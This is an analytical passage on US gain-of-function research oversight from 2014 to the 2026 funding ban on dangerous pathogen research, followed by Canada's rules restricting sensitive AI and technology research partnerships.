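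NIH identified 21 projects that contained experiments subject to the pause, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). Some were hard to describe as threats. Researchers studying MERS, which had appeared only in 2012 and killed about 35 percent of the people known to have caught it, wanted a small laboratory animal in which to test vaccines and drugs. That could mean adapting the virus to make the animal ill. The pause covered viruses made more harmful in mammals, but a virus adapted this way would not necessarily be more dangerous to people.

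The White House had allowed exceptions when an agency head found the research urgently necessary for public health or national security. NIH eventually exempted ten of the 21 projects it had stopped, including work on animals for MERS research. The wording was probably too broad, since NIH had to exempt nearly half of the projects, but the exemptions also show that the mistake could be corrected.

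Two influenza projects without an exemption kept their grants and spent the money on other research until the pause ended, according to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). A laboratory in this position had to stop an experiment but could still pay its staff, so the pause did much less damage than a termination would have.

The pause was meant to give the government time to develop a permanent policy. In 2016 the NSABB concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research carried enough risk to need more oversight. It recommended that any experiment that could produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans get an extra review before being funded. It also wanted the government to find ways to oversee such work in the United States regardless of who funded it, as the Fink committee had recommended twelve years earlier.

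### The 2017 framework

In December 2017 HHS adopted a framework for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight", or P3CO, and NIH lifted the pause. The framework covered research that the funder reasonably anticipated would create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". It did not list agents. A microbe was a potential pandemic pathogen if it was likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and likely to be highly virulent. It was "enhanced" if someone had increased its transmissibility or virulence.

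This definition could cover a virus unknown in 2017, which a list of names could not do. To avoid catching routine work, HHS excluded natural pathogens, however dangerous. It also excluded surveillance, such as collecting and sequencing samples, and vaccine development and production, such as growing fast-multiplying strains of a virus.

The agency that received a proposal decided whether to refer it to a panel of HHS officials. The panel applied eight criteria, including that the benefits justified the risks, that the laboratory could do the work safely, and that no safer method would answer the question equally well. The agency did not have to follow the panel's recommendation.

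The panel reviewed only four projects, all of them referred by NIAID.

| Referred | Research | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Airborne transmission of a bird flu virus | Funded with changes to the terms |
| 2018 | Transmission of bird flu viruses in mammals | Funded with changes to the terms |
| 2019 | Part of a programme of influenza research centres | NIH funded the programme without the enhanced-pathogen work |
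| 2024 | Not made public | No part funded |

The first two were the projects that had continued during the pause by doing other research, and the panel found no safer way to answer their questions equally well. The government did not fund the enhanced-pathogen part of the third project, but official accounts of the panel's decision differ. GAO reported in 2023 that the panel had found the project acceptable with further precautions and that NIH funded it after the researchers switched to other methods. HHS lists the enhanced-pathogen part as not acceptable as proposed.

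The count of four referrals in about seven years leaves out proposals that changed before they reached the panel, so it may understate how common this research is. NIAID's procedures allow researchers to modify or remove the experiments that would trigger a review, or to submit a new proposal. Some researchers may have found a safer method, and others may have given up a useful experiment to avoid the delay of a review. ASPR had a simpler policy of refusing to fund any gain-of-function research.

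### What GAO found in 2023

GAO's auditors had another explanation for the small number of referrals. The panel could review only the projects that funding agencies chose to send it, and HHS had never explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant. One expert told the auditors that some people would take the phrase to mean more likely than not, while others would refer a project only if it was certain to produce an enhanced pathogen.

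HHS and CDC officials agreed that the phrase was subjective. NIH officials said the criteria were clear enough, but NIAID had written its own guidance advising staff to include doubtful cases. GAO reasonably took this as a sign that the official wording needed clarifying.

The auditors also found that HHS did not disclose who sat on the panel or how it applied the eight criteria. Officials replied that staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research, and that details of a review could reveal a scientist's unpublished ideas. These are good reasons to withhold names and proposals, but weaker reasons to withhold a description of the panel's expertise and how it reached its decisions, which GAO asked HHS to publish. As of December 2025, HHS had not carried out these recommendations or the recommendation to define "reasonably anticipated".

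The select agent list applies to private laboratories as well as to those with grants. HHS did not add SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, because hospitals and testing centres that handled it would then have faced extra reports and inspections during the pandemic. The law let HHS waive those requirements for no more than 60 days. In November 2021 the department instead added only certain artificial combinations of SARS-CoV-2 with the original SARS virus. A list of materials treats a diagnostic laboratory and a gain-of-function laboratory alike if they hold the same virus, and HHS avoided this problem by listing viruses that had been modified in a particular way.

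### The argument over scope

Advocates of stricter rules thought the 2017 framework was too narrow. Their main example was a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH told Congress in October 2021 that it had not sent the project for P3CO review because nobody had shown that the bat coronaviruses could infect humans. In one experiment, mice infected with an altered virus became sicker than mice infected with the original. NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report this result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. NIH also said that the viruses were too different from SARS-CoV-2 to have caused the pandemic.

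The case shows a weakness in the definition, though it doesn't show that the project was dangerous to the public. Officials screening the grant asked whether the starting viruses were already a known threat to people, but the research was partly meant to find out whether such viruses could become one. The requirement for high virulence raised a similar problem. SARS-CoV-2 kills a far smaller share of the people it infects than SARS or MERS, yet it did much more damage because it spread more widely.

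Some critics thought better definitions would not be enough. Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby argued in 2014 that certain experiments carried unacceptable risks even under strict safety rules, according to the literature review in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025). Others pointed out that scientists could answer many of the same questions with less hazardous viruses. Like the 1976 guidelines, the rules that depended on grants might not reach private or foreign research, as the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* noted.

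Virologists, by contrast, complained that the restrictions were too broad. "Gain of function" describes ordinary techniques that they have used for decades to learn what a gene does, and they objected to putting this work in the same category as making a pandemic virus. Less dangerous substitutes often behave differently from the real virus, so they can't answer every question about how it spreads or causes disease. Virologists also warned that broad rules would hold up surveillance and vaccine research, where delay could lead to deaths. A vaccine strain has to grow well, and a surveillance laboratory has to ask whether a new virus could spread among people, so someone applying a loosely worded list can take either task for gain of function.

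The evidence on benefits is mixed. For its 2026 report, GAO reviewed 18 articles and policy reports and interviewed eight experts. Seven of the experts said the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, though one of them called the advances incremental. The literature was divided on how far this knowledge had led to vaccines or treatments. There was broad agreement that the research could be dangerous if a pathogen escaped or someone released it.

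The best example of harm from vague rules is the MERS work halted by the 2014 pause, though NIH let some of it resume. The 2017 framework explicitly excluded surveillance and vaccine production, so it is hard to blame it for stopping either. It may still have discouraged work near the boundary, but no study has measured this as Furman and colleagues measured the effect of the stem-cell rule. The biosecurity case has a better-documented example in the EcoHealth grant, but it also rests on a danger that everyone hopes will never be observed.

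In early 2023 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity largely sided with those who wanted oversight to cover more research. It recommended reviewing experiments that could make any pathogen a serious pandemic threat, even if the resulting pathogen was only moderately virulent, and ending the blanket exclusions for surveillance and vaccine work. It also recommended that the rules on dual-use research of concern cover many more agents.

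### The 2024 policy

The White House adopted much of this advice in May 2024. Its new policy combined the DURC rules and the pandemic pathogen rules, which agencies had applied separately, into one system with two categories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

Category 1 replaced the DURC test. It still combined listed agents with listed effects, but the agent list expanded from 15 to cover all select agents, every pathogen in the highest of NIH's four risk groups and most of those in the second highest. This added the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. The drafters exempted some widely studied pathogens, including HIV and the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. The list of effects grew from seven to nine. A project that involved both a listed agent and a listed effect still had to meet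 the general definition of DURC to fall into Category 1.

Category 2 replaced the P3CO definition and covered "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential". Any pathogen could qualify, regardless of what it had been before the experiment, so the reasoning that had kept the EcoHealth grant from review no longer applied. The pathogen no longer had to be highly virulent. Projects in this category needed approval from a federal department as well as review by the institution and the funder.

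The policy also defined "reasonably anticipated", as GAO had asked, using the "non-trivial likelihood" standard that reappears in the 2026 policy. For in silico research, it encouraged but did not require institutions to watch for computer models that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

The people who would have to run the system found it hard to understand. In October 2024 Gillum and colleagues brought together 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and scientists for two days in Reno, Nevada. The participants supported the policy's aims but found its language ambiguous and repetitive, and said that the funding agencies had not told them how to apply it. One participant said that the staff responsible "literally don't know how to apply this", and some feared that universities would interpret the same rule differently. They also worried about the cost, for which there was no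 new money, and about research moving to places with weaker rules.

The organisers chose the participants by invitation, and nobody had yet used the policy, so the workshop is better evidence of confusion than of lost research. Some of that confusion would probably have faded as agencies issued guidance. But the complaint is serious because the system relied on local staff to make the first decisions. The 15-agent list had been too narrow, but a biosafety officer could apply its first part in minutes, whereas Category 2 required the same officer to predict whether an experiment on almost any microbe might create a pandemic threat.

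The 2024 policy was never tested that way. Institutions had spent a year preparing for it to take effect on May 6, 2025, but on May 5 President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace it. In July 2026 the government issued the current ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research.

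## The 2026 US ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research

Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed on May 5, 2025, stopped the 2024 policy a day before institutions had to comply with it. The order also cut off federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" (DGOF) research while officials wrote a replacement policy. The replacement, which they issued in July 2026, made the cut-off permanent for research that meets its definition of DGOF and lets agencies fund research near the boundary of that definition after an independent review.

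### The suspension of 2025

In the White House order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the President accused the Biden administration of allowing this research with too little oversight. He gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. Meanwhile, OSTP was to tell agencies how to end funding for such work by foreign entities in "countries of concern" or countries with inadequate oversight, and how to suspend it in the United States. The Congressional Research Service notes that the President also asked for a strategy on research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered.

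Two days later, NIH announced in an *Implementation Update* (2025) that it had stopped accepting new applications for DGOF research, and it told grant holders to look for such work in their own laboratories. On June 18, it announced in a second *Implementation Update* (2025) that it would terminate the foreign projects and suspend the domestic ones. Grant holders had twelve days, until June 30, to report any projects that NIH had missed. NIH staff and researchers were thus sorting projects at the same time, using a one-paragraph definition.

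NIH accepted no requests for exceptions, although it had exempted nearly half of the projects it stopped in the 2014 pause. Funders suspended 40 projects in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2014 but still a tiny share of the research NIH supports. The count excludes any applications that scientists would otherwise have submitted after May 7, 2025.

OSTP missed its deadline by more than ten months. The final policy is dated July 20, 2026, and the White House released it on July 28.

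### The funding table

The United States Government sorts restricted life sciences research into four groups, two of which agencies may still fund.

| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| DGOF research | None |
| Potential DGOF research | Allowed after an independent body has checked that the project is not DGOF research |
| Research in a country of concern, or research outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern | None |
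| Other research abroad that could threaten public health, safety, or economic or national security, in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed after the funder has assessed the threat and the institution's ability to oversee the work |

The policy calls the two foreign groups "international research of concern", which is a little misleading. The third row depends only on the partner, however safe the research is, so a butterfly survey in a country of concern would lose its funding just as an influenza experiment would. The fourth row does depend on the research, but the head of the funding agency decides whether a country's oversight is good enough.

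### Seven outcomes and a test of consequences

To count as DGOF, research with a biological agent must seek, achieve or have "a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making the agent more harmful
2. disrupting immunity to it, or the effectiveness of a vaccine
3. making it resistant to useful treatments or preventive drugs, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
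5. changing which species or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

A footnote to the first outcome adds the creation of mirror organisms. These are hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary cells, and some scientists fear that immune systems would not recognise them.

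The new policy drops the list of agents but still lists seven outcomes, which are very nearly the seven effects in the 2012 policy on dual-use research of concern. The government's description of the change as "a shift from the previous list-based approach to a risk-based approach" is therefore partly right. The new policy can apply to almost any agent, and a project that meets the definition gets no money, whereas in 2012 it would usually have received a plan to reduce the risk.

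The seven entries are also not all of the same kind. A reviewer has to forecast whether an experiment will make a virus more transmissible, but can tell from the proposal whether it aims to recreate an extinct virus or build a mirror organism. The last outcome and the footnote therefore work more like a list of experiments.

The 2026 policy also covers more agents than the 2025 order, which dealt with infectious agents and toxins that can cause disease. It takes its definition of a biological agent from the criminal law on biological weapons, which includes any microorganism that can harm a living thing, spoil food or water, or damage equipment. The law firm Butler Snow's *New federal policy prohibits certain gain of function research* notes that the requirements could therefore apply to research on any biological agent, if the outcomes and consequences are serious enough. The sixth outcome,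 which covered only human populations in the order, now also covers animals and plants.

The definition includes so many agents that its second half is nearly all that narrows the ban. Research involving a listed outcome is covered only if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The government defines these as substantial harm to one or more critical areas, such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Examples include an uncontrolled outbreak that fills hospitals until the health system stops working properly, and trade losses in an important farm commodity. The harm can also come from an information hazard, meaning knowledge that is dangerous in itself, so a perfectly contained experiment might still qualify because of what its authors would publish.

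The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now and welcomes the policy, describes all research in the seven categories as prohibited. His description overlooks the policy's test of consequences, without which the government would have banned a good deal of ordinary microbiology.

The definition also leaves unclear whether benefits can exempt research from the ban. In its statement of purpose, the government writes that some research should not go ahead "in any circumstance" because its benefits do not outweigh its risks. But under a footnote to the definition, reviewers should weigh the benefit of research that will contribute to medical countermeasures, such as drugs and vaccines, against the possible harm. Either this benefit can exempt some research that could cause a disaster, or the footnote has no effect. The 2012 policy was clearer about one such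 case, since it excluded work that disrupted a vaccine for a good clinical or agricultural reason.

The 2026 policy also lacks the 2017 framework's exclusion for surveillance, though it states in general terms that it does not prohibit the development of essential medical products.

### Where prohibited research begins

Potential DGOF research is research that "could potentially result in" one of the seven outcomes. The test of societal consequences is the same as for prohibited research, so the two categories differ only in whether the researchers are aiming for the outcome and how likely it is.

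The policy thus sorts outcomes into three levels of likelihood. Highly unlikely outcomes don't count. Outcomes with a "non-trivial likelihood" make a project potential DGOF research, and outcomes with a "substantial risk" bar it from funding. The government does not define "substantial risk" or attach a number to any of the levels. A 10 percent chance is clearly more than trivial, but the policy's wording allows a reviewer to call it substantial or not.

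A project that seeks a listed outcome falls into the upper category even if it will probably fail. A project that produces a listed outcome is also placed there in hindsight, even if nobody expected the result.

Two invented projects show how these steps might apply. In the first, a food scientist wants to develop a yoghurt bacterium that survives freeze-drying better. On a literal reading, the bacterium is probably a biological agent, since it could spoil milk in the wrong tank. The project also seeks a listed outcome, because greater stability is part of the fourth outcome. Only the last step clears the project, since nobody can describe a plausible route from a hardier yoghurt bacterium to a national emergency. Two reviewers could disagree about the first step but would almost certainly agree on the result.

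The second project is harder to classify. A plant breeder wants to test whether ten new garden roses resist mildew, a common fungal disease, by growing them beside infected roses for several summers. Mildew harms plants, so it counts as a biological agent. The breeder hopes the roses stay healthy and is not trying to change the fungus. But fungi sometimes adapt to infect plants that used to resist them, which would arguably be a change in host range.

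One reviewer could reasonably decide that the trial adds nothing to what happens in any garden and give it no further thought. Another might see a non-trivial likelihood of adaptation over several summers. A third, who has watched resistant varieties fail, might call the risk substantial.

They could also disagree about the consequences. Diseased roses are not a national problem, but roses belong to the same plant family as apples and strawberries, and the government's examples include trade losses in a farm commodity. Depending on the combination of answers, the breeder gets ordinary funding, months of review, or no funding. A sensible panel would surely let the trial go ahead, but the breeder has to classify it before any panel sees it.

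The policy's wording on dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research sometimes makes it harder for researchers to decide what to do. A researcher whose funded project has not been through the independent review should halt it if it "has the potential to meet the definition of potential DGOF research", so the researcher has to judge whether the work might count as research that might be dangerous. The policy's table allows funding for potential DGOF research, yet its definition of a risk mitigation plan says that it is not a plan for carrying out "DGOF or potential DGOF research". Presumably the plan is meant to change the experiment until it is no longer dangerous. If so, the review serves more to redesign risky work than to approve it, and a project whose scientific value depends on the risky step would not pass.

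### Review and enforcement

A scientist who thinks a proposal may meet either definition must analyse its risks and benefits before submitting it. The institution must set up a panel of at least five people with relevant expertise to help. If the agency is interested, the scientist and the panel prepare a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan, which the agency passes to the independent review body. The body makes a recommendation and the agency decides. Agency heads can ask for a review within 30 days for work that responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security, if its benefits exceed its risks.

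This arrangement addresses some of GAO's complaints about the 2017 panel, which was secretive and depended on referrals from funding agencies. The new body will receive researchers' attestations as well as agency referrals. It must provide its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and report publicly on its recommendations each year. It may not be independent, however, because the funding agencies set it up and officials will sit on it.

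The government relies mainly on the attestations to find out what researchers are doing, and most attestations will be negative. The review body may audit up to 25 percent of the negative ones each year, but it could audit none. Even if it audited 25 percent, a wrong negative attestation would have only a one in four chance of being checked. If every life sciences applicant attests, auditing that many would give a single committee thousands of files a year, so the real share will probably be much lower.

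Heavy penalties compensate for this. A scientist can lose eligibility for funding for up to five years for a deliberate false negative, but also for a "failure to recognize and report" DGOF research that nobody had anticipated. The penalty could therefore apply to a failure of judgement, although agencies have discretion and might well be lenient with honest mistakes.

Liability under the False Claims Act is narrower because that law requires a false statement made knowingly or recklessly. Vague wording helps the researcher because it is hard to prove that someone lied about whether a risk was "substantial" when the government never defined the word. But this is unlikely to reassure an institution's lawyers, who can avoid the argument by telling scientists to declare every doubtful project as potential DGOF research, or to drop it. The review body would be overwhelmed with declarations, and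 there would be no record of the projects that were dropped.

### Research without federal money

The 2026 policy leaves privately funded research to an interagency working group, which is to explore regulations, legislation or other measures. In mid-November, the law firm Jones Day (2026) still described this as future work. The US has no general laboratory safety statute with enforceable penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service, although the select agent rules are a partial exception.

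A federally funded institution must report its privately funded DGOF and potential DGOF research each year but doesn't have to stop it. The government "strongly" encourages institutions to develop procedures for preventing DGOF research but doesn't require them to. A university could therefore report a project that no federal agency would be allowed to fund and let it continue without breaking the policy.

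Companies that take federal life sciences money are in the same position, because the definition of a research institution includes them. A company that takes none has no duties, but the warning about its chances of later federal funding or contracts still applies. That warning would worry a firm that hopes to sell vaccines to the government more than one that expects no dealings with the government.

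Officials could at least learn from the annual reports how much of this work exists, which nobody seems to know now. The public may learn less, because agencies will treat the information as proprietary where appropriate.

### The exemption for work done by computer

The exemption for in silico research covers developing models and software, and using them to design new agents such as viruses. It does not apply if a proposal includes plans to make or modify a dangerous agent, even if the idea came from a computer. It also does not apply if the work involves an entity of concern, so a team at a listed foreign institution may not receive federal money even to train a model.

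The 2024 policy encouraged institutions to watch for dangerous computer models. Under the new policy, OSTP will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. The policy sets no deadline for this group, does not require it to report, and gives it no power to restrict anything. The policy also lists more than a dozen kinds of expertise that the independent review body should include, such as cybersecurity and law enforcement, but the list omits AI.

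The administration had already warned in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that AI could open new routes to making harmful pathogens, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes. In June 2026 the heads of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who signed an open letter asking Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA orders. But the administration was also promoting AI in biotechnology through its Genesis Mission, a research programme that began in November 2025. A ban on computational biology would have conflicted with this programme, though Nextgov doesn't claim that this explains the exemption.

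There is a scientific case for limiting the ban to laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the evidence, found that AI so far helps people much more with digital tasks than with physical ones. In one set of tests, novices who used language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices who had only the internet. But in a randomised trial with 153 participants, access to the models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. No published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that scientists then made and tested.

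This evidence is already becoming outdated. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and a later analysis argued that such studies overstate how much the need for practical skill protects us. Biologists have also used models trained on DNA to design complete genomes for phages, viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 of the designs produced working viruses in the laboratory. Phages are harmless to people, and a working virus is still far from one that could cause a pandemic.

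A more basic objection is that one team can build what another has designed. Suppose one team uses federal money to design an organism on a computer and publishes the design, and another team uses private money to make the organism. The first project is exempt, and the ban doesn't cover the second. Judges faced a similar question in *Sherley v. Sebelius*, when they had to decide whether deriving stem cells and experimenting on them were one piece of research or two. The 2026 policy assesses each proposal separately, which makes it easy to apply but also makes it fairly easy for researchers to avoid the ban by splitting up the work.

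Exempting research that doesn't handle microbes also fits poorly with the government's own definition of harm. If dangerous information can count as a significant negative consequence, a published design for a more harmful virus looks like a strong example, yet the team that produced it is exempt.

Released models raise the same problem. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Chan and colleagues recount that other researchers then trained it further on 110 such viruses, which gave it a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. A funder that reviewed only the original project would have seen the precaution but not the later training.

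A separate policy that also stems from the 2025 order adds a check at the point where a design is made into a molecule. It requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that follow screening rules. The deadline is July 13, 2027, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for its researchers. Synthesis is a sensible place to intervene because every design has to go through it. But the policy is a condition of federal funding, so it applies to the same people as the ban. AI can also help design sequences that look unlike any known threat, and the screening may miss them.

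In *Nature*, Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey propose that policies on dual-use research reflect the risks from AI while acknowledging the benefits of genetically modifying viruses. The 2026 policy includes a promise to monitor the risks from AI.

### Supporters and critics

The official case for the ban is that some experiments are too dangerous to be worth doing. In *Announcement*, his statement as NIH director, Bhattacharya (2026) called the policy the first explicit prohibition on DGOF research. It is the first to prohibit the category by name, but in 1976 NIH refused to fund some experiments of the same kind, such as giving microbes resistance to useful drugs. In *The Wall Street Journal*, Bhattacharya added that everyone in biomedical research must assess and monitor risks, and that the government will hold researchers, institutions and funders accountable for doing so.

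He also compared the policy to the physicist Enrico Fermi's care in 1942, when Fermi calculated, before starting the first nuclear chain reaction, that it had no chance of blowing up Chicago. The comparison shows the right attitude but makes the policy seem more rigorous than it is. Virologists usually can't calculate the risk as Fermi could, which is why the policy relies on words such as "substantial" and "non-trivial".

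Wain-Hobson likes the policy because he thinks that scientists know better than any official where their experiments might lead, and that having to write down the risks will make them stop and think. He also sees the review of borderline work as an advantage, because no list could cover everything biologists will come up with.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) complains that the definitions are broad, the penalties high and the line between dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) and potential DGOF research ambiguous. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, says the country should invest in facilities and training so that scientists can do the work safely. Wain-Hobson dismisses the ASM's objections, partly because the Fink report set out similar categories in 2004. But the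 Fink committee proposed only reviewing such experiments, so its list is weak support for a ban. The ASM has not shown how much research will stop.

The policy does not completely end funding for gain-of-function studies, so some criticism of it is mistaken about what it does. Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a California hospital, told Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that completely ending this funding undermines the main defence against new diseases. In the same article, the consultant Brenna Doran asked what gap another oversight committee would fill. Her question is fair, and GAO's findings about the old panel provide a fairly good answer.

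Some people who wanted tighter rules are uneasy about these. In May 2025 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wrote in *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* that the order included promising steps but also threatened crucial research. Marc Lipsitch, then at Harvard, cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, while other experts called its wording vague and too broad.

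Officials then had more than fourteen months to improve the wording, and they defined societal consequences and the lower threshold of likelihood. Lipsitch was still not satisfied, according to *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists. He complained that the policy could be too lenient or too strict. This seems the most accurate criticism, because it applies whichever error one fears more. A strict agency and a lax one could both follow the policy faithfully and fund quite different research.

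### Late guidance

Agencies could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing examples and thresholds. The policy set several deadlines, counted from July 20.

| Due | Task |
|---|---|
| October 18, 2026 (90 days) | Agencies set up the independent review body |
| November 17, 2026 (120 days) | Agencies issue guidance to research institutions, and officials draw up the lists of entities of concern |
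| January 16, 2027 (180 days) | Institutions set up their review panels, and agencies put the new terms into awards |

The policy's opening section gives department heads 180 days to issue "implementation guidance", but a later section gives funding agencies 120 days to issue guidance. The drafters may have meant two documents, one on each department's own procedures and one for universities. NIH treats 120 days as the deadline.

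NIH doesn't appear to have met the deadline. In late November, a week after it passed, Harvard Medical School still listed the policy as a future change and was advising researchers to watch for agency guidance. NIH had published its guidance on DNA synthesis on November 13. The review body was due in October, but there was no public sign of it by early December. The lists of entities of concern are harder to check because officials only have to publish them "as appropriate".

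Universities may now have to set up panels and train staff by mid-January with little time to study the instructions, which may not arrive at all. The drafters apparently meant to give them 60 days. The terms that make compliance material to payment, and so strengthen any case under the False Claims Act, are also not due to appear in awards until January.

The delay most affects the researchers whose projects NIH suspended in June 2025. NIH will lift the suspension only when both the guidance and the review body exist. Until then, the suspension covers both the research that the policy bans and potential DGOF research, which the policy allows NIH to fund after review. By early December 2026, some of those projects had been suspended for more than 17 months without a committee to determine which category they belonged to.

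## Canada, China and the European Union: existing lists that name AI research

The US ban on dangerous gain-of-function research usually does not cover a team that trains an AI model to design viruses if nobody plans to make one. Canada, China and the European Union have rules that name AI research. Canadian funders refuse grants for AI research when a team member has ties to certain foreign institutions. Chinese institutions must put some AI projects through a second ethics review, and the EU's defence research fund will not pay for certain autonomous weapons.

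### Canada's two lists

The Canadian government announced its policy on January 16, 2024, according to slides from NSERC (2024), the country's main funder of science and engineering research. The government wanted to keep foreign militaries and security services from acquiring technology through university research, without slowing the research. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *New Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern* (2023) describes work in a sensitive area as "not a concern on its own" and strongly encourages such work with like-minded partners.

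A project is ineligible only if it matches both the list of sensitive technology areas and the list of research organisations. So a chemist at a listed university can still win a grant for research outside the sensitive areas.

The technology list has eleven categories. Cryptography is on it, as are genetic engineering and synthetic biology. The seventh category is "Artificial Intelligence and Big Data Technology", and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada defines AI there as "the science of making computers behave in a manner that simulates human behaviour/intelligence". The definition is only an introduction, because the policy applies to a project only if it advances one of the sub-categories. There are six:

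- AI chipsets, meaning chips custom-designed to run AI calculations more efficiently than general-purpose chips
- computer vision, which extracts meaning from photos and videos
- data science and big data technology, including data mining and predictive analytics
- digital twins, which are virtual copies of physical objects that use live sensor data and AI to predict how the object will behave
- machine learning, including "deep learning, evolutionary computation and neural networks"
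- natural language processing, including the methods behind chatbots, machine translation and predictive text.

These six sub-categories cover most of what university AI departments now do. They set no threshold of cost, computing power or ability, so a small network that one student trains on a laptop counts as machine learning as much as a very large language model does. They also make no exception for research on making AI safer. A project on programs that reason from hand-written logical rules might not be restricted, because it fits the definition of AI but does not clearly fit any of the six sub-categories. In that case the government only encourages the researcher to choose partners carefully.

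AI research can also fall under other entries, such as biometric recognition or self-driving vehicles. The entry for advanced weapons, which mentions autonomous weapons, has no sub-categories, so it covers any project that advances a weapon technology.

In February 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) published a second technology list covering eleven broad areas, and said it did not replace the first. Departments can use the newer list for any policy, but grant applicants should keep using the older one. The government plans to review the older list in light of the newer one.

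### Using AI and advancing it

A project that only uses a listed technology is exempt. The Government of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to sort data for a social science project. But if she makes advances in AI during the project, she must report them to the funder.

The exemption for projects that only use a listed technology is important because researchers in almost every subject now use machine learning, but it is hard to apply. A project advances a listed technology if it aims to produce knowledge that "contributes to progress" in developing it, however small the contribution. A hospital team that plans to train a standard neural network to find tumours in scans is plainly using the technology. If the team expects to modify the network because the standard one misses small tumours, and to publish the modification, it is probably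 advancing computer vision as well. Much applied research in machine learning falls between these two cases.

Canadian officials tell researchers who are unsure whether their work is sensitive to err on the side of caution. This is reasonable advice because a team with no listed ties loses very little by declaring its work sensitive. Each named member signs a form and the application goes ahead. Under the 2026 US policy on pathogens, by contrast, a cautious declaration can send the project to an outside committee for months. Canada's list of subjects can be very broad because the list of partners is the main limit on which projects are affected.

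### An application, from the form to the audit

Suppose three professors want a grant to develop a better training method for language models. Their project advances machine learning and natural language processing, so they must check the list of organisations. One professor has an unpaid visiting appointment at a listed university. An affiliation includes any organisation where someone works, holds an appointment or conducts research, so her unpaid appointment counts. She must end it or leave the team before the application can proceed.

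The policy counts only current ties, so an appointment that ended last year would not matter. The government justifies this limit on grounds of procedural fairness. It also makes the rule much easier to follow, although someone who has just left a listed laboratory may still have close friends there and fully intend to return. The policy does count a formal obligation to return.

Each professor then completes an attestation form (Government of Canada, 2024). They give their name, primary affiliation and email address, with an optional link to a public profile, and attest that they have read, understood and complied with the policy. The lead applicant collects the forms and uploads them as a single file. Each professor is responsible for the accuracy of their own form, but the lead applicant and the university must not include anyone they know to have a listed tie.

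The student does not sign anything, because she has no named role in the application. But she must comply for as long as the grant pays for her work, and the professors must make sure she understands this before she starts. Anyone who joins later must first end any listed ties.

Publication can also cause a breach, because the policy treats papers from the project as part of the funded research. The professors therefore cannot bring in a co-author from a listed institution to help write up the results. If a team member leaves and then takes a job at such an institution, the professors can still credit her earlier work on the project. The government also exempts very large international consortia that list hundreds or thousands of members as authors on every paper, provided the members with ties to listed institutions took no direct part in the funded work.

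Twice a year, the funders randomly check how applicants classified their research, with help from subject experts where necessary. They also send Public Safety Canada, the department responsible for national security, a sample of the forms for projects that applicants declared sensitive, along with each grant's title and public abstract. The department receives little personal information beyond a name and a primary affiliation. This protects privacy, but a researcher probably has a good chance of hiding a second, unpublicised appointment.

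A researcher who makes a false attestation can lose the rest of the grant. Depending on how serious and deliberate the breach was, the funder may also demand repayment and bar the researcher from federal funding, either for a fixed period or permanently. The random checks happen after the award, so they don't delay funding decisions, but some of the money may already be spent by then.

The policy covers grants to universities and their affiliated institutes from four federal funders. It does not cover scholarships, fellowships, internships, programmes that fund only colleges, or the government's own scientists, who have separate security rules. The policy also does not stop a company that pays for its own AI research from working with any listed organisation.

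### Which organisations are listed

The policy names no country, but every organisation on the first list was in China, Iran or Russia, and most were Chinese. Officials chose them for their links to military and state security bodies, so the concentration in these countries may simply reflect where they think the greatest risks are.

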